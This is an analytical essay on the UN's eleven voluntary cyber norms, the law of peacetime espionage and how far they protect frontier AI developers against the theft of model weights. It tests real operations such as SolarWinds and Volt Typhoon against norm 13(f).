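# UN cyber norms, peacetime espionage and the protection of frontier AI developers

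## How states came to agree rules for cyber operations

The United Nations cyber norms are eleven voluntary expectations of how states should behave towards each other in and through computer networks. Experts from twenty governments agreed the list in June 2015. That December the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, called on all members to be guided by it, and UN talks have built on the same eleven ever since. (UN documents speak of "ICTs", for information and communications technologies, where newspapers write "cyber".)

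Under the central norms on the list, a state should not damage another state's critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that the other state designates as essential, such as power, water, health and finance. The list includes no norm against spying, which left the status of espionage unchanged in 2015. That omission now also affects the companies that train the most capable AI models, because a thief can copy their most valuable possession, a set of files, without damaging anything. Whether rules drafted with power stations in mind could protect such a company depends on the details of the rules and on how states change them.

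### Copying, hiding and switching off

A cyber operation is any act by a state, or by hackers working for it, that enters, alters, copies from or disables a computer system without permission. The term covers very different behaviour, from copying an electricity company's files to disabling the computers that control its power supply.

In cyber espionage, a foreign intelligence service might get into the company's network and copy its contracts, engineering drawings and emails about next winter's gas purchases. The company still has all its files, the lights stay on, and years may pass before anyone notices.

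The service might instead copy little or nothing but keep its access, through a spare administrator account and a hidden program, so that it could cut the power in a later crisis or war. This is called prepositioning, and it does not yet disrupt the company's work. If the service later blacks out a city by opening the circuit breakers or wiping the computers that operators use to run the grid, it has carried out a disruptive operation.

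Espionage and prepositioning begin with the same kind of break-in. The intruder steals an employee's password, sends an email with a malicious attachment, or finds a flaw in a device that faces the internet. (In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states listed firewalls, routers and virtual private networks among increasingly vulnerable technologies.) From that first machine the intruder maps the network, collects more passwords and moves towards the computers that matter. Up to this point a spy and a future saboteur do the same things with the same tools. They may even take the same files, since a diagram of the control network is useful both to an analyst studying a rival's grid and to a planner who wants to switch it off.

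An engineer who finds an intruder partway through an operation therefore cannot be sure whether it is spying or preparing for a later attack. Sometimes there are clues, such as a program that can only destroy data or an intruder in the control network, which holds few secrets. Often there are none, and a government can turn a spying operation into preparation for an attack by changing its mind. A rule that allowed intruders to copy data but not to hide in a network for a later attack would have to depend on their purpose, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to determine.

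### What a frontier AI developer has to lose

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until the outputs become useful. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model.

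Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, a lot of money and people with rare skills, but a thief who has the weights needs almost none of these. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot disable or recall it.

The distinctions from the electricity company example also apply to AI developers. A state that copies a developer's model weights commits espionage, and the developer's own model keeps working, while a state that corrupts the weights or halts a training run commits a disruptive operation. For the electricity company, losing a day's power is plainly worse than having a day's emails stolen, but an AI developer might well prefer a week's outage to the theft of its weights.

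### From a Russian proposal to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a proposal for a binding legal agreement. *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the motive as a wish to hold back the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. Its author, James Lewis, is an American who worked as a consultant to the 2015 expert group, so his account is partly an insider's. The proposal did not win consensus, but the General Assembly passed a resolution on the topic in December 1998, and its *Report of the First Committee* (2015) lists another for every year up to 2014.

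The First Committee handles disarmament and international security for the General Assembly, and placing the cyber talks there has shaped them. Cybercrime went to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and states have since agreed a binding convention on it. No part of the UN took up espionage. Lewis writes that UN negotiations routinely leave it out because it is politically too difficult.

In the First Committee's field, the work went through two kinds of body. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small body of experts, sent by governments, who study a problem in private and try to agree a report. An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts six GGEs and two OEWGs on cyber security since 2004. Four of the GGEs and both OEWGs agreed substantive reports.

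| Body | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First GGE | from 2004 | No consensus |
| Second GGE | 2009–2010 | Short report proposing work on norms |
| Third GGE | to 2013 | Report: international law applies in cyberspace |
| Fourth GGE | 2014–2015 | Report with the eleven norms |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–2017 | No consensus |
| Sixth GGE | 2019–2021 | Report with guidance on applying the norms |
| First OEWG | 2019–2021 | Report, agreed by all member states |
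| Second OEWG | 2021–2025 | Three progress reports and a final report |

The fourth group, which matters most, had twenty members, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel. It met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the group "noted" a rival proposal, a code of conduct for information security from China, Russia and four Central Asian states. In UN usage, noting a proposal does not commit anyone to it. The group then recommended its own list of norms.

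Russia then introduced Resolution 70/237 on behalf of 25 states, including the United States, China and North Korea. It welcomed the report and called on UN members to be guided by it in their use of information technology. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 23 December 2015, according to the catalogue entry for *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). All UN members have endorsed the norms in the sense that none asked for a vote and later consensus texts have repeated the commitment.

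The shared effort behind the agreement did not last long. The fifth group considered several drafts, including on the last day of its final meeting, but reached consensus on none of them, according to its 2017 report to the UN General Assembly. *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace* (Basu, Poetranto and Lau, 2021) attributes the failure to a dispute about the law of armed conflict. Cuba, backed by China and Russia, argued that writing that law into the text would make cyber war look legitimate.

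After that the process split. A Russian-sponsored resolution created the first OEWG and an American-sponsored one created the sixth GGE, and the two ran side by side. Russia wanted a forum of all states that could rewrite the norms and move towards binding commitments. The United States and its allies wanted to explain and apply the existing norms. Both bodies still agreed reports in 2021, and a second OEWG then carried on alone. It held eleven sessions under a Singaporean chair, Burhan Gafoor, and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025.

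That report changed the norms very little. Lewis calls the 2015 agreement the "high-water mark" of the UN negotiations. He mentions two failed proposals for new norms in the OEWG, one on access to information technology and one on countermeasures. The second OEWG's achievement was procedural. It agreed on a permanent body, which starts in 2026. Until then each group had a fixed term, and its diplomats spent part of their time arguing about what should come next. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a chapter from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this achievement as arguably equal in weight to the work on substance.

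### The Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism succeeded the OEWG. States agreed the Mechanism's outline in 2024, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it. The OEWG's final report added the missing parts, and the Assembly adopted the report without a vote on 1 December 2025 in *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025). The Mechanism held its first plenary on 20–24 July 2026.

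Each year the Mechanism holds one week of plenary and one week of meetings in two thematic groups. One group covers specific security challenges and the other covers capacity-building, which in practice means training, equipment and advice for states that have little of their own. The groups can hear outside experts and send draft recommendations to the plenary, but they cannot adopt anything. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. The Mechanism may also set up temporary groups on particular subjects, which is one way it could discuss a topic such as AI without changing its basic design.

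The Mechanism holds a review conference every five years, which puts the first in 2030. Digital Watch's *OEWG adopts third annual progress report (APR)* explains that the conference assesses how well the Mechanism works and can modify it by consensus. The conference also decides the number and scope of the thematic groups.

Under the consensus rule, a text passes when no state objects. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes the rule as giving any state a de facto veto. This seems right, because any government can block a new norm, including those most active in the behaviour it would restrain. Global Partners Digital (2026) reported in April that Russia, with Iran's support, wanted the same rule for all the work of the thematic groups, including their agendas.

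Another worry is that a permanent body puts less pressure on states to agree. Delegations to the OEWG settled on its texts because a session was about to end. EU Cyber Direct expects the Mechanism to improve implementation of the existing norms before it produces any new ones. Lewis reports a fear that it will end up like the UN committee on outer space, which he calls famous for its inaction.

Companies and other outside organisations can apply for accreditation to attend plenaries and speak in set sessions of the UN talks, but only states negotiate and make decisions. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. According to EU Cyber Direct, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the first round, including many operators and researchers with years of involvement. An AI developer that wanted UN protection would have to persuade a government to ask for it.

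### Voluntary norms beside binding law

International law binds states through treaties, such as the UN Charter with its ban on the use of force, and through custom. Custom is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. A state that breaks international law must end the breach and make reparation to the injured state for the damage. The injured state may also respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would be unlawful if they were not a response to the breach.

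The norms in the UN cyber texts are not legally binding, so no court can hold a state liable solely for ignoring one. Other states can still criticise that state, expel its diplomats or impose sanctions that the law already allows. The General Assembly's call for states to "be guided" by the 2015 report did not turn the norms into law, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

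The 2015 experts wrote that the norms are not meant to restrict or forbid anything that international law otherwise allows. The final report of 2025 repeats this and adds that norms neither replace nor alter states' legal rights and obligations. A state therefore cannot excuse an unlawful attack by pointing out that the norms are only voluntary. But the norms also do not make a lawful operation unlawful, so a government that believes peacetime spying is lawful can endorse all eleven norms without contradicting itself.

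Read strictly, the sentence is also a little puzzling. Under one of the norms, states should not harm each other's emergency response teams, the national or sector teams that handle cyber incidents. Either this repeats existing law and adds nothing, or it discourages states from doing something lawful. The 2025 wording suggests an answer by describing norms as "additional specific guidance" on what responsible behaviour is. A government can then call an act irresponsible without having to prove that it was illegal, which would be much harder to do in public and in a hurry.

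The OEWG's 2024 progress report to the UN General Assembly contains a checklist of practical steps for each norm, and these steps are also voluntary. For example, if an attack seems to come from another state's territory, the victim should notify that state, and the state should acknowledge receipt, which does not mean it agrees with the complaint. Lewis considers this a low baseline and points out that states have not agreed on a way to verify whether anyone follows the norms.

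The norms faced their first serious test months after the experts had finished, when, as Basu and colleagues recall, hackers with links to Russia cut the electricity in part of Ukraine for almost seven hours. The attack took place on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution that Russia had introduced. No UN body was responsible for deciding whether it breached the norm on critical infrastructure. Lewis accepts that states often breach such principles but still thinks they provide a framework for stability over the long term. The norms did not help Ukraine's grid operators that evening, but they gave other governments an agreed text to judge the attack against.

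## What the critical infrastructure norms forbid

Judging the Ukrainian blackout, or any other cyber operation, against the UN norms starts with their exact wording. The eleven norms are listed as (a) to (k) in paragraph 13 of the 2015 UN General Assembly report, and diplomats usually refer to them by letter. Norm 13(f) is the norm against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. Norms 13(g) and 13(h) concern protecting infrastructure at home and helping other states whose infrastructure is attacked, and 13(k) protects emergency response teams. Norm 13(e) concerns human rights, and its references to privacy are the closest the list comes to addressing surveillance.

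### The conditions in norm 13(f)

Under norm 13(f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches its obligations under international law and deliberately damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. An operation that does not meet all of these conditions does not breach the norm.

The norm covers only operations that states "conduct or knowingly support". A state conducts an operation when its own soldiers or intelligence officers carry it out, and supports one when it pays, equips or directs the hackers. A government that leaves criminal hackers alone is harder to classify, because doing nothing is not obviously support. This gap is partly filled by norm 13(c), under which states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The phrase "knowingly support" also excuses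 a government that supplies a hacking tool without knowing what the recipient will do with it, or that can plausibly claim not to have known.

Even when a state did run the operation, the victim has to show it. The 2015 experts wrote that states should substantiate their accusations, and that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. This caution is technically justified because intruders routinely work through computers they have hijacked in other countries, but it also helps governments that want to deny involvement.

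The legal condition excludes the most operations from the norm. It limits 13(f) to operations that are contrary to the responsible state's "obligations under international law". Read literally, 13(f) therefore forbids only what the law already forbids, and a government accused under it can reply that its operation was lawful. The rules most obviously at issue are the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs, and respect for sovereignty. States agreed in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), the closing text of the second OEWG, that a cyber operation short of force may still violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention, "depending on the circumstances", but they did not specify which circumstances. Whether an intrusion that only copies files breaches any of these rules is disputed, and the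 answer depends on the law of peacetime espionage.

The legal condition also explains why people call 13(f) a peacetime norm, although the word "peacetime" does not appear in it. During a war, the law of armed conflict sometimes permits an attack on a power station that supplies an enemy army. An attack of that kind breaches 13(f) only when it is unlawful.

The 2015 experts left the legal condition out of the summary at the front of their report. The summary says only that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use. This wording helps an accuser, but a state that cites paragraph 13 in its defence has the stronger argument, because that paragraph contains the actual recommendation. The United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), from the first OEWG, repeats the recommendation with the legal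 condition included, and all member states agreed to it.

The norm also has a condition of intent. A spy whose clumsy program crashes a hospital's server has not intentionally damaged the hospital. If a state releases self-spreading software against one country's banks and it reaches hospitals in another, the state may not have intentionally damaged those hospitals either, but this is less certain because the spread may have been easy to foresee. The intent condition leaves a serious gap for reckless operations, which can do as much harm as deliberate ones.

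The wording is also ambiguous because "intentionally" stands before "damages" and may apply only to that verb. The norm would then also cover accidental impairment, for instance when a state's spies overloaded a telephone exchange. This would be a real restriction on espionage inside power and telephone networks. Governments that spy on such networks are unlikely to accept this reading, and the word order in the summary ("intentionally damages or otherwise impairs") suggests that "intentionally" applies to both verbs.

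The norm covers only operations that damage the infrastructure or otherwise impair its "use and operation". Wiping a control computer counts as damage. Flooding a telephone exchange with calls may leave the equipment intact, but it impairs the exchange's use because customers cannot get through. Copying files neither damages infrastructure nor impairs its use, so most cyber espionage falls outside the norm, even if a court would find the intrusion unlawful.

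The 2015 experts set no minimum for how serious the damage must be. The Netherlands used the phrase "intentionally and substantially damages" in a proposal to the first OEWG about the core systems of the internet, but "substantially" does not appear in 13(f). A brief and trivial outage would count as damage under the text, though it seems very unlikely that a government would pursue one diplomatically.

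The sentence ends with the words "to provide services to the public", which most naturally apply only to impairment. On that reading, impairment would count only if it affected a public service, while damage to critical infrastructure would count regardless. An attack that merely slowed a power company's payroll computers for a day would not count, because the electricity supply would continue. In practice this condition excludes less than it seems to, because each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical.

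### The 2021 guidance

Six years later the sixth GGE, with experts from 25 states, explained each norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). The group called its explanations an "additional layer of understanding". The report keeps the wording of 13(f), including all its conditions, and adds five paragraphs on the norm's purpose and how a state might follow it.

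The experts first gave reasons for protecting critical infrastructure. Damage to it puts the population at risk, and can spread from one system to the next, within a country and beyond it. It can also escalate, "possibly leading to conflict". The experts then gave examples of sectors that can count as critical, among them energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and electoral processes. They added infrastructure that serves several states at once, such as the technical systems on which the whole internet depends. Because they were writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, they singled out hospitals and medical facilities.

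A list of example sectors may lead attackers to treat any sector missing from it as a permitted target. Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States raised this risk in the first OEWG and proposed a sentence to address it. The sixth GGE included much the same sentence in its guidance, stating that naming some sectors does not stop states from designating others as critical and does not condone malicious activity against sectors it did not name.

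The last paragraph of the guidance encourages governments to adopt policies and laws to ensure that operations they conduct or support, and that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure, are consistent with 13(f) and with international law. It adds that such operations should be subject to "comprehensive review and oversight". The experts evidently assumed that states run operations near each other's infrastructure, and they wanted somebody in government to check them beforehand. Such a review would cover some operations that the norm does not forbid, because an operation may affect a power company without damaging it. A foreign government has no way of knowing whether the review took place.

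### Protecting, helping and leaving the responders alone

Norm 13(f) restricts what states do to others, whereas under 13(g) a state should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure from cyber threats, guided by a 2003 General Assembly resolution. The sixth GGE left the choice of measures to each state, including those for restoring service after an incident. It also encouraged states that host infrastructure used abroad to work with its owners across borders. In the 2025 United Nations report, states added more detail, mentioning risk assessments, staff training and national regulation.

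Norm 13(g), which asks states to protect their critical infrastructure from ICT threats, is the only part of the infrastructure norms that a state can carry out without a rival's cooperation. It also applies to espionage, at least indirectly, because "threats" is not limited to damage. A water company that keeps out spies is following the norm as much as one that keeps out saboteurs, but the norm does not put the spies in breach.

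Under norm 13(h), states should respond to two kinds of appropriate request. The first is a request for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. The second is a request to curb malicious activity that comes from their own territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure, "taking into account due regard for sovereignty". A helper therefore cannot simply enter the victim's networks, and a victim cannot demand to search computers abroad.

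The 2021 experts' report describes how a request for help might work. The victim state sends the request, ideally on a common template that gives complete information. The other state acknowledges receipt, works out whether it has the people and skills to help, and if so says what it can offer, on what terms and by when. It should offer what is "reasonably available and practicable", if necessary with the help of private companies, but is not expected to guarantee a result. States can find whom to contact in a global directory of national contact points, launched in May 2024. The UN Secretariat tests the directory every six months with a "ping" to see who answers.

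Norm 13(h) applies to "malicious ICT acts", with no requirement of damage, intent or illegality. A state that finds an intruder hiding in its power grid can therefore ask for help under 13(h) even if it could not prove a breach of 13(f). However, the obligation to respond falls on whichever state the activity comes from, and that state may be responsible for it. A government that ordered an operation is unlikely to investigate it on request, and will more probably acknowledge the message and deny involvement.

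A foreign team that repairs a network also learns how it works, which is a risk for the state that asked for help. The sixth GGE acknowledged this in its guidance on the neighbouring norm 13(c), which says that states providing assistance should act in good faith and should not use the opportunity for malicious activity against the requesting state. This is a rare passage in which the experts came close to discussing spies, though they did not use the word.

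The emergency response teams in 13(k) have the firmest protection on the list. States should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems of another state's authorised teams. The 2015 experts did not limit this norm to activity that violates international law or to harm that reaches the public. The teams find intrusions, warn each other and help victims recover, which is so useful to everyone that there is little need to ask whether harming them is otherwise lawful. In return, a state should not use its own teams for malicious activity against others.

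The two halves depend on each other because if one country's team also hacked for its government, teams elsewhere would stop sending it reports of newly discovered flaws, and attacks on it would be easier to excuse. The sixth GGE therefore urged states to respect the teams' independence and avoid drawing them into politics. It suggested that governments publicly declare that they will not use their teams for attacks, and that they separate the teams' functions from those of other agencies. It also noted that many states class the teams as critical infrastructure, in which case 13(f) protects them too.

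Whether 13(k) also covers spying on a response team is less clear. Copying a team's files leaves its systems working, so it does them no harm in the narrow sense. But the team holds reports of unrepaired flaws, which a thief could use against every organisation that had reported one. In their 2021 guidance, the experts mentioned harm to the teams and to trust in them, as well as to their computers. A team that was spied on could therefore argue that 13(k) had been breached, with more support than a power company would have in the same position. 13(k) protects only "authorized" teams, so a company's own security staff would presumably not be covered unless its government had authorised them.

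### Privacy and surveillance in norm 13(e)

Norm 13(e) comes from a human rights tradition, unlike the other norms. It asks states to follow two Human Rights Council resolutions about rights on the internet and two General Assembly resolutions about digital privacy, so that they fully respect people's rights, among them freedom of expression. The General Assembly adopted the first of the privacy resolutions in 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American signals intelligence agency, revealed how widely the agency collected communications abroad. The privacy resolutions were therefore at least partly about spying, but 13(e) refers to them by number and does not mention spying.

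The 2021 experts were more direct, writing that "arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance" may have particularly negative effects on human rights, above all on privacy. This is as close as the two expert reports come to criticising a form of espionage. The passage concerns mass surveillance, so it does not obviously cover intercepting one minister's telephone. The surveillance must also be arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves governments free to defend programmes that their own laws authorise and their own courts supervise.

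Norm 13(e) also concerns people, because these resolutions treat privacy as a human right. It protects a customer whose calls a foreign agency records, but does little to protect a company whose designs the agency copies. Model weights are not part of anyone's private life, so a state would not breach 13(e) merely by stealing them. If it also stole the stored conversations of millions of users, the norm would become relevant, but only to that part of the theft.

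### Where the agreed texts mention spying

A search of the main reports since 2015 for the words "espionage", "intelligence" and "theft" shows that espionage is completely missing from what states have agreed.

| Report | "espionage" | "intelligence" | "theft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, GGE report, 2015 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| United Nations, GGE report, 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
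| United Nations, first OEWG, 2021: agreed report | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| United Nations, first OEWG, 2021: annexed proposals | Once, from China | Once, from China, about sharing information on terrorism | Once, from China |
| United Nations, second OEWG, 2025 | Absent | Only in "Artificial Intelligence" | Only of cryptocurrency |

An older exception is the second GGE's report (United Nations, 2010), in which the experts noted increased reporting that states were developing information technology "as instruments of warfare and intelligence". They wrote this in their description of threats, and it did not lead to a recommendation about spying in the 2015 report that set out the eleven norms.

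The three hits from 2021 are all in China's written proposals. The chair of the first OEWG attached these and other countries' suggestions to a summary that he issued on his own responsibility, and he warned that it did not reflect consensus. Under the heading "Data security", China proposed that states "shall not conduct or support ICT-enabled espionage against other states", and it gave mass surveillance and the theft of important data as examples. The wording is stronger than that of the UN norms, which use "should" rather than "shall", and it makes no exception for ordinary intelligence work. States did not include it in the agreed report. China's own record on cyber espionage, as American and European governments describe it, makes its motives hard to take at face value, but the proposal shows that such a norm can be drafted.

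In 2025 states wrote about the tools of spying instead. They noted a growing market in ready-made products for breaking into computers, and feared that easy access would increase malicious use. In the same paragraph, they stressed that such products could be used in ways consistent with international law, and that action against the market should not stop states from obtaining tools for lawful purposes. This caveat implies that states expect to keep breaking into some computers, as police forces do with a judge's warrant and intelligence services also do.

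One passage in the 2021 guidance comes nearer to protecting secrets. Norm 13(i) concerns the supply chain, the companies and products through which software reaches its users, and asks states to seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The sixth GGE suggested that states could prohibit the introduction of such functions where they may compromise the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems. Espionage breaches confidentiality. However, the suggestion is for national measures, and it covers secret access built into a product as well as the exploitation of flaws in one. It does not obviously cover an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

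### Four operations measured against 13(f)

The table below applies these conditions to four real operations. Governments have blamed Russia for two and China for the other two, and both countries deny responsibility. The table assumes the accusations are right, because otherwise the norm's first condition would fail and the others would not matter.

Before the attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015, intruders had spent months inside the networks of regional electricity distributors. They then took over the operators' controls, opened circuit breakers at many substations, and wiped computers to slow the recovery. In 2020, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

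The SolarWinds operation came to light in December 2020. Intruders had slipped a hidden program into updates of Orion, a network management product made by the American company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed the updates. The intruders then picked a much smaller number of those customers, including American government departments, and copied their emails and other files. The United States attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

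Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the company and Western governments link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that the group had gained access to the networks of companies in communications, energy, transport and water, and in some cases had kept it for at least five years. The agencies judged that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering, and concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

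Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to China, broke into several large telecommunications companies in intrusions that became public in 2024. The American government says the group stole customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people in politics and government, and some information the companies held because of court-ordered surveillance.

| Condition in 13(f) | Ukraine's grid | SolarWinds | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
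|---|---|---|---|---|
| State conducts or knowingly supports it | Met if the American charges are right; Russia denies it | Met if the American attribution is right; Russia denies it | Met if the allied attribution is right; China denies it | Met if the American attribution is right; China denies it |
| Breach of international law | Very probably met | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Intent | Met | Intent to copy | Intent to disrupt later, on the American reading | Intent to copy |
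| Damage or impaired operation | Met | Not met, unless the clean-up counts | Not yet met, or disputed | Not met |
| Critical infrastructure serving the public | Met | Met for some victims | Met | Met |
| Result under 13(f) | Breach | No breach | Disputed | No breach |

The Ukrainian case is the kind of operation the 2015 experts had in mind, and it clearly meets every condition. The only legal uncertainty is which rule Russia broke. Russia had seized Crimea the year before and was supporting an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine, so one lawyer might apply the law of armed conflict, which protects civilian objects, and another might apply the rules on force or intervention between states at peace. It is hard to argue that blacking out homes in western Ukraine was lawful.

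SolarWinds was one of the most serious intrusions ever found, but it lacked the effect that 13(f) requires, because no public service stopped. Civilian agencies did lose the use of the affected product while they investigated, but only because the American government, the victim, ordered them to disconnect it or switch it off. If the disruption of removing an intruder counted as impairment by the intruder, every spy discovered in critical infrastructure would put his government in breach of 13(f), and the experts can hardly have meant this when they left espionage out. The better complaint rests on 13(i), since the intruders hid a harmful function in a trusted software update. But that norm mostly concerns what governments should do to secure the supply chain, and the ban on tampering with it has to be inferred.

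Salt Typhoon is the clearest example of an operation that norm 13(f) does not cover. Telecommunications is on the 2021 list of example sectors, the companies serve the public, and the operation was deliberate. But customers' calls still went through, so the norm does not apply. Norm 13(e) is a more promising basis for complaint, because collecting the call records of large numbers of people resembles mass surveillance. The accuser would have to show that the collection was arbitrary or unlawful, and that a state owes a duty of privacy to people outside its own territory. Governments disagree about the second point, and some with large intelligence services would not want it established, because it would also restrict their own collection.

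### Whether prepositioning breaches the norm

Volt Typhoon is the hard case because the group has not damaged any infrastructure, although its access gives it the means to do so and, if the American assessment is right, it intends to.

The first argument that unused access to critical infrastructure does not breach norm 13(f) is the norm's wording. It covers activity that "damages" infrastructure or "impairs" its operation, in the present tense, and does not mention attempts, preparations or threats. The experts used different wording in 13(k), which covers activity "to harm" response teams and can plausibly include an operation that has not yet succeeded. The first OEWG also received proposals for broader language. Armenia proposed that states should refrain from any action that might result in "attempted disruption" of the integrity of critical infrastructure, and Iran wanted states to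 condemn and prevent "attempted threat" against it. Neither phrase entered the agreed report. A state that had kept its access for five years without using it could therefore say that it had complied with 13(f) throughout.

One answer is to treat the operation as a whole. A state that breaks into a grid, studies the control system, installs a program to shut it down and then runs the program has conducted one activity, and that activity damages infrastructure. On this view, the early steps are already part of the forbidden act. The argument is strongest when the intruder has left behind a program that can only destroy, since nothing else explains its presence. It is weakest when the intruder has only a stolen password and a quiet connection. Volt Typhoon mostly worked this way, relying on the victims' own administrative tools and leaving little malicious software behind. The argument also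 has a logical difficulty, because if the state never uses its access, there is no damaging act for the early steps to be part of.

A second answer relies on the 2021 guidance, under which governments should review operations that "may impact" another state's infrastructure. Placing a hidden means of shutting down a water system is plainly such an operation. But the review is meant to ensure that the operation is consistent with 13(f), so the question of what 13(f) forbids remains. The guidance may show that careless prepositioning is bad practice, but it does not settle whether approved prepositioning breaches 13(f).

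One could also argue that the infrastructure is already impaired. An operator who knows that a foreign service can open the valves no longer fully controls the plant, and may have to take parts of it offline or run them by hand. This is partly true, particularly for a plant that cannot trust its safety systems. But the plant was working normally before the discovery, and the consequences afterwards are the same as for any intrusion, including one by spies. As with SolarWinds, an argument that covers Volt Typhoon on these grounds would also cover Salt Typhoon.

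As 13(f) is written, the stronger view seems to be that prepositioning does not breach it until somebody uses the access. Prepositioning can still conflict with 13(a), under which states should cooperate to prevent practices that "may pose threats to international peace and security". In 2021 the sixth GGE drew from this that states should refrain from activities that "can threaten" peace. Neither phrase requires damage, so both fit prepositioning much better than 13(f) does. But they are so general that a government could apply them to almost anything it dislikes, which is probably why accusers prefer 13(f).

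A ban on prepositioning would need different wording. The simplest change would be to forbid operations intended to disrupt critical infrastructure, whether or not any disruption follows. In the first OEWG, Ecuador proposed similar wording for the technical systems behind elections, saying that states should not conduct operations "intended to disrupt" them. This approach would bring back the problem of proving an intruder's purpose, and China rejects American agencies' inferences about Volt Typhoon's purpose.

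In the meantime, the victim can use norm 13(h) to ask another state to curb malicious activity coming from its territory. The activity need only be "aimed at" critical infrastructure. Even this request would have been awkward in the case of Volt Typhoon. The group passed much of its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, so the traffic appeared to come from the United States when it reached a water company or a port.

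## What international law says about spying in peacetime

Norm 13(f) and the other UN norms do not make otherwise lawful operations unlawful, so a government whose files have been copied by a foreign intelligence service must look elsewhere in international law for a rule the service has broken. No general treaty governs peacetime espionage, although a few treaties protect particular targets, such as embassies, from spying. Otherwise, the government must rely on customary international law, particularly the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory.

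Lawyers and governments have drawn three conclusions from this thin material. Some say spying is permitted because nothing forbids it, and others say international law neither permits nor forbids it. A third group says a state breaches another's sovereignty whenever it breaks into computers there, even if it does no damage.

### Permitted because nothing forbids it

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, disagreed. It held that limits on a state's independence cannot be presumed, so France had to show a rule against the prosecution, which it failed to do.

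If the same reasoning applies to espionage, a government needs no permission to spy. Paul Ney, then the chief lawyer of the American defence department, came close to saying this in a speech in March 2020. *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces the passage and is part of an online reference work by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Ney pointed out that no treaty bans espionage and that many states practise it, which suggests that no customary rule bans it either. He also argued that many states had said nothing in public about countless known intrusions, so nobody could claim that states agreed on a ban.

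Silence is weak evidence, though, because a government may not know that it has been a victim, or may not want the intruder to learn what it has detected. States that spy are also reluctant to defend the practice. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) cites research showing that no state accused of violating another's sovereignty by a cyber operation had claimed a right to do so. This weakens the case for a positive right to spy, because a customary right requires states to act in the belief that the law permits their conduct. It weakens Ney's argument much less, because he claimed only that no general prohibition exists. To support that, he needs to show disagreement among states, not an open claim of right.

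### Neither permitted nor forbidden

A strict reading of the *Lotus* judgment leaves no room for a middle position, since the law allows whatever it does not forbid. The middle position makes sense if it means that calling an operation espionage neither makes it unlawful nor excuses it when it breaks another rule. This fits the conduct of governments fairly well, since they prosecute foreign spies, employ their own and avoid saying what the law is. *The UN GGE is dead*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, lists espionage among the law's "grey areas".

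The best-known statement of this position is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book in which an international group of legal experts, convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to Jensen (2018), a member of the group, every expert had to agree to a rule before it was included, and a commentary under each rule records where they differed. More than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, commented on drafts. The book has no legal force and gives only the experts' opinion of the law as it stood in June 2016.

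Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by states does not in itself violate international law, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so". The experts defined such espionage as using cyber capabilities secretly, or under false pretences, to gather, or try to gather, information. Jensen detects an "almost apologetic tone", because the experts avoided saying that espionage is permitted.

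The method can be unlawful if, for example, a program that copies a hospital's records also disables its machines, or an agent crosses a border to install it. Interface, a Berlin think tank, quotes the experts' conclusion that one unlawful aspect makes the whole espionage operation unlawful. In many of the cases the experts considered, the method violated the duty to respect sovereignty.

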